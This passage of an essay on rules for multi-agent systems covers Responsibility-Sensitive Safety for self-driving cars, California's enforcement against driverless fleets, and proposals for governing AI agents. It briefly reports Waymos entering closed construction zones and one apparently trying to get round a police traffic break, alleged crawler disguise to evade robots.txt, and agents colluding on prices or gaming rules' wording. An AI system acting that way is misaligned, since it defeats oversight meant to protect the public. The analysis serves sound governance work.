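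A simple "give way to the right" rule soon led to deadlocks. Designing a law by hand therefore takes care, and Shoham and Tennenholtz asked whether a computer could do it instead. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed law works, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. With just 30 possible prohibitions, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations to consider. The prohibitions also interact. Banning one action may make another reliable, but some agent may need the banned action to reach its goal.

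The search becomes manageable if an agent consists of separate parts, such as its position and its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. It is also manageable if agents have few options at each moment, a fixed number of goals, and a short, fully predictable route between any two goals. If the routes can be long or unpredictable, or the number of goals can grow, the problem is NP-complete again. But designers have to solve it only once, before the robots start work.

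Several laws may be useful for the same group. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) prefer the law that restricts agents least, because an agent whose goals or abilities change can then adapt without disturbing the others.

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when agents have different designers, it may be irrational for them to follow some laws. Robots, like drivers, need no enforcement to keep right. The long wait may need enforcement, because a robot that skipped it might finish sooner and leave the others to deal with the disruption.

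### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has proposed fixed rules of this kind for cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set them out as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

They wanted a proof of safety because test driving can't provide one. A company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause a death less than once in a billion hours, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. It would have to start again whenever it changed the software. The Waymo safety figures that Bindley cited covered 100 million miles.

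RSS is meant to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident and that it allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Avoiding every accident is impossible, because a car with traffic on every side can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS expresses in numbers the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under its five basic rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must also be careful where it can't see far, and avoid any accident it can without causing another.

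For two cars driving in the same direction, the first rule becomes a minimum gap:

safe gap = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed and *r* is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, and then brakes at *b* or more. The front car brakes at *B* or less. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

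In one example, two cars travel at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² before it responds, and it then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

safe gap = 5 + 0.25 + 15.125 − 6.25 = 14.125 m

In the worst case, the rear car covers 5.25 m before it reacts. By then it is going 11 m/s and needs another 15.125 m to stop, while the front car stops in 6.25 m.

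The rear car doesn't have to keep this gap at every moment, since another car may pull in ahead of it. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking by at least *b* within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. The gap always becomes too short before a collision, and this response then prevents the collision as long as the front car keeps to its assumed limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised this part of RSS in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and proved that there are no collisions.

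A car can work out the response the rules require to each of its neighbours separately and then follow the strictest, without a central controller or messages from other cars. This depends on wording the rules so that the required responses don't conflict. If the rules also told a front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, the front car could be required to brake and accelerate at once.

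RSS leaves a lot to each car's judgement, such as which route to take and whether to make room for someone who wants to merge. Keeping a safe gap also doesn't determine which of two cars should go first when neither has priority. When somebody pushes in, the rule against insisting on right of way requires the other car to brake, and Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to exploit this kind of yielding.

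### The numbers behind a safe gap

Critics can fairly object that the parameters decide how cautious traffic will be. The next table changes one assumption at a time in the same example. It also shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 4.5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumption | Safe gap | Cars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| **As above** | 14.1 m | 1,930 |
| **Rear car takes 1 second to respond** | 22.8 m | 1,320 |
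| **Front car might stop instantly** | 20.4 m | 1,450 |
| **Rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more** | 9.1 m | 2,650 |

All four lines use the same formula, and the busiest lane carries twice as many cars as the emptiest. A company that wants shorter gaps can assume better brakes. The proof still holds, but only for cars with those brakes. If the front car in the original example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 1.25 m shorter than the formula assumes, and in the worst case the rear car hits it.

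Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They want regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another, and they suggest different values for people, robots and icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users but leaves the values open, which seems right for a technical committee, though someone still has to choose them.

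### Enforcing the rules on a car with no driver

According to *Vision Zero* (2019), from the same company, the guarantees hold when all agents comply with RSS. On ordinary roads, the police encourage compliance by fining drivers. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* notes that driverless cars in California had long been exempt from traffic tickets.

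The exemption ended on 1 July 2026 under Assembly Bill 1777, which Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, names as the law behind the change. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, explains the procedure:

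1. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.
3. The company must pass the notice on to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was putting people at risk.
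4. A company that misses the deadline can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

The department then reviews the incident and decides what the company must do. Its spokesperson Jonathan Groveman, quoted in the Miami Herald, said the manufacturer is responsible because it is the one that can correct the car's behaviour. The memo sets no fine for the offence itself, and its procedure has the accused company report the offence to the department. It would be safer if the police also sent the department a copy.

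San Francisco's parking tickets, which the city could already issue to driverless cars, are a discouraging sign for enforcing rules on fleets. Enforcement should be easier than with individual drivers, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and one correction can change them all. But Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo got 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, about $115 each, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). Waymo got 577 of the tickets on one stretch of road near Pier 39. The fleet was growing quickly, so the totals don't show that each car parked worse. But a company that collects hundreds of tickets in one place either can't fix the problem or doesn't find the fines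 worth avoiding. Waymo says it pays them and is working on its parking.

Losing a permit is a much stronger threat. On 18 May 2026, Waymos drove into active construction zones on freeways. The department imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused its freeway rides, updated the software and resumed the rides in late July. In November, three Waymos entered another closed construction area, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that another Waymo appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car holds back the vehicles behind it. From 11 November, the department barred Waymo from operating without drivers on any freeway in California, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety".

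Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before California's ban on its freeway driving ends (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The company said that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo, which had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, also stopped it in its other markets.

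The ban, imposed through a permit, changed the behaviour of the whole fleet, which more than a year of parking tickets hadn't done, but it also stopped safe freeway trips as well as dangerous ones. The incidents also show how much a few rules can miss, since a car could keep a perfect RSS gap behind the Waymo in front while both drove into a closed lane.

California has also added rules for emergencies. According to Maxwell, local officials can order companies to clear their cars from an area within two minutes, which makes the city's "avoid the area" warnings binding. In July, the US road safety regulator demanded that companies explain by the end of the month how they would stop their cars from driving into emergency scenes (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*).

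### AI agents that meet as strangers

A police officer dealing with a Waymo can see whose car it is, and the state knows where to send a notice. AI agents on the internet have no equivalent of a number plate. A sales agent that gets a thousand requests in a minute may not be able to tell whether they come from a thousand customers or from one person running a thousand copies of a program. If an agent breaks a promise, its owner can delete it and start another under a new name.

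To remedy this, Chan and colleagues propose in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information such as which system it is, who is responsible for it, and whether it has passed safety tests or been involved in earlier incidents. A seller's agent could then refuse to deal with agents that have no identifier, which would give owners a reason to register theirs even if no law required it.

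*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, extends the idea to shared tools outside the agents. Some would certify how an agent behaves or tie it to a person or company that can be held to account. Others would give agents common ways to communicate and make binding commitments. A third kind would let people report incidents and undo an agent's actions. In the lake game, agents could see who had taken too many fish and respond the following month, but on an open network an agent needs an identifier and a record before anybody can punish or forgive it.

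*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens even when agents want the same thing. In one of the paper's demonstrations, two language models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They usually failed, while models without this special training rarely did. A shared protocol would largely solve that problem, much as a law to keep right does. It does less for agents with conflicting goals, which may also need sanctions. Collusion is harder to prevent this way, because a reliable way to communicate and make commitments also helps agents that want to fix prices.

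*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how harm could spread through a whole system in two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. On the grid, trading agents might all react to a price in the same way and make it swing, or keep prices high without agreeing to. In the welfare scenario, agents end up giving people something like a social score, although nobody set out to build one. The scenarios are not measurements, but they show a weakness in any plan that certifies agents one at a time, because every agent could pass its own test and the market could still fail, as with the group biases in the naming game. A regulator would need records of how agents interact as well as a list of the agents themselves.

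### What is in use in 2026

Developers have made the most progress on protocols. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a standard way to use outside tools and data. With Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025, an agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do, how to reach it and how others must prove who they are. These protocols let agents from different companies work together, but they don't specify which agent should yield when two need the same resource.

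The web has a much older social law for software. Since 1994, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Visiting programs are supposed to read the file and follow it, but nothing forces them to. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its programs to get round such restrictions. Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare also supports cryptographic signatures that let a program prove who runs it. A site can then reliably tell which visitors have followed its rules before, although signatures can't make a program follow them.

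Registries are less developed. Some networks list the agents or tools they accept, but there seems to be no general equivalent of a vehicle register.

Liability rests mostly on ordinary law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong fare advice its website chatbot gave a passenger. That case was simple because it involved one company and one customer. Suppose instead that a buyer's agent misreads a seller's message and orders a thousand boxes of screws when its owner wanted a thousand screws. The buyer chose the agent, another company built it, a third trained the model, and the seller's agent may have worded the offer badly. Groveman's reasoning about cars would put the cost on whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake, but it is hard to say who that is here.

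A fixed rule can help assign responsibility as well as coordinate agents. Under RSS, if a gap becomes unsafe and the cars collide, the car that didn't respond properly is responsible. A trading protocol could require the buyer's agent to repeat the quantity and total price before an order counts. If the agent skips that step, its owner pays. People could then settle many disputes from the logs, without working out why a language model acted as it did.

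### Objections to fixed rules

Rules tend to take effect late. California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1777 in September 2024, and it took effect 21 months later. Maxwell cites a Reuters report that Waymo plans to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. A law written for one size of fleet could therefore take effect when the fleet is several times larger. The number of AI agents can grow faster still, because adding one doesn't require building a car. A partial solution is to fix the form of a rule and let a regulator adjust its numbers, as RSS allows. That helps when traffic gets heavier, but not with problems the rule doesn't cover, such as the construction zones.

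Compliance is also cheaper for large companies, relative to their size. To answer first responders within California's 30-second limit, a company needs at least one person on duty day and night. That takes at least four full-time workers, whether the company runs 20 cars or 4,000. Large companies write many of the rules as well. Mobileye sells the kind of system that RSS describes, and Google and Anthropic launched the two agent protocols. Small companies still benefit from shared rules, because without a common protocol a newcomer would have to reach an agreement with every established company. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted laws partly so that people could add new robots without reprogramming the old ones. Expensive certification puts small companies at more risk than shared rules do.

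The hardest objection is that agents can follow a rule's wording and still defeat its purpose. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports a penalty for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A company could avoid the penalty by clearing every car in 29 minutes, which would be far too late for many patients. If a website allows each agent 100 requests a minute, an owner who wants 1,000 can launch ten agents, unless the site can tell that they share an owner. Trading agents forbidden to discuss prices may still keep them high by watching each other, as in the grid scenario.

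A vaguer standard, such as the duty of care, handles these cases better because a court can ask whether a company acted reasonably, not only whether it stayed within the limit. But the court decides months later, and a car with half a second to respond needs a rule it can calculate.
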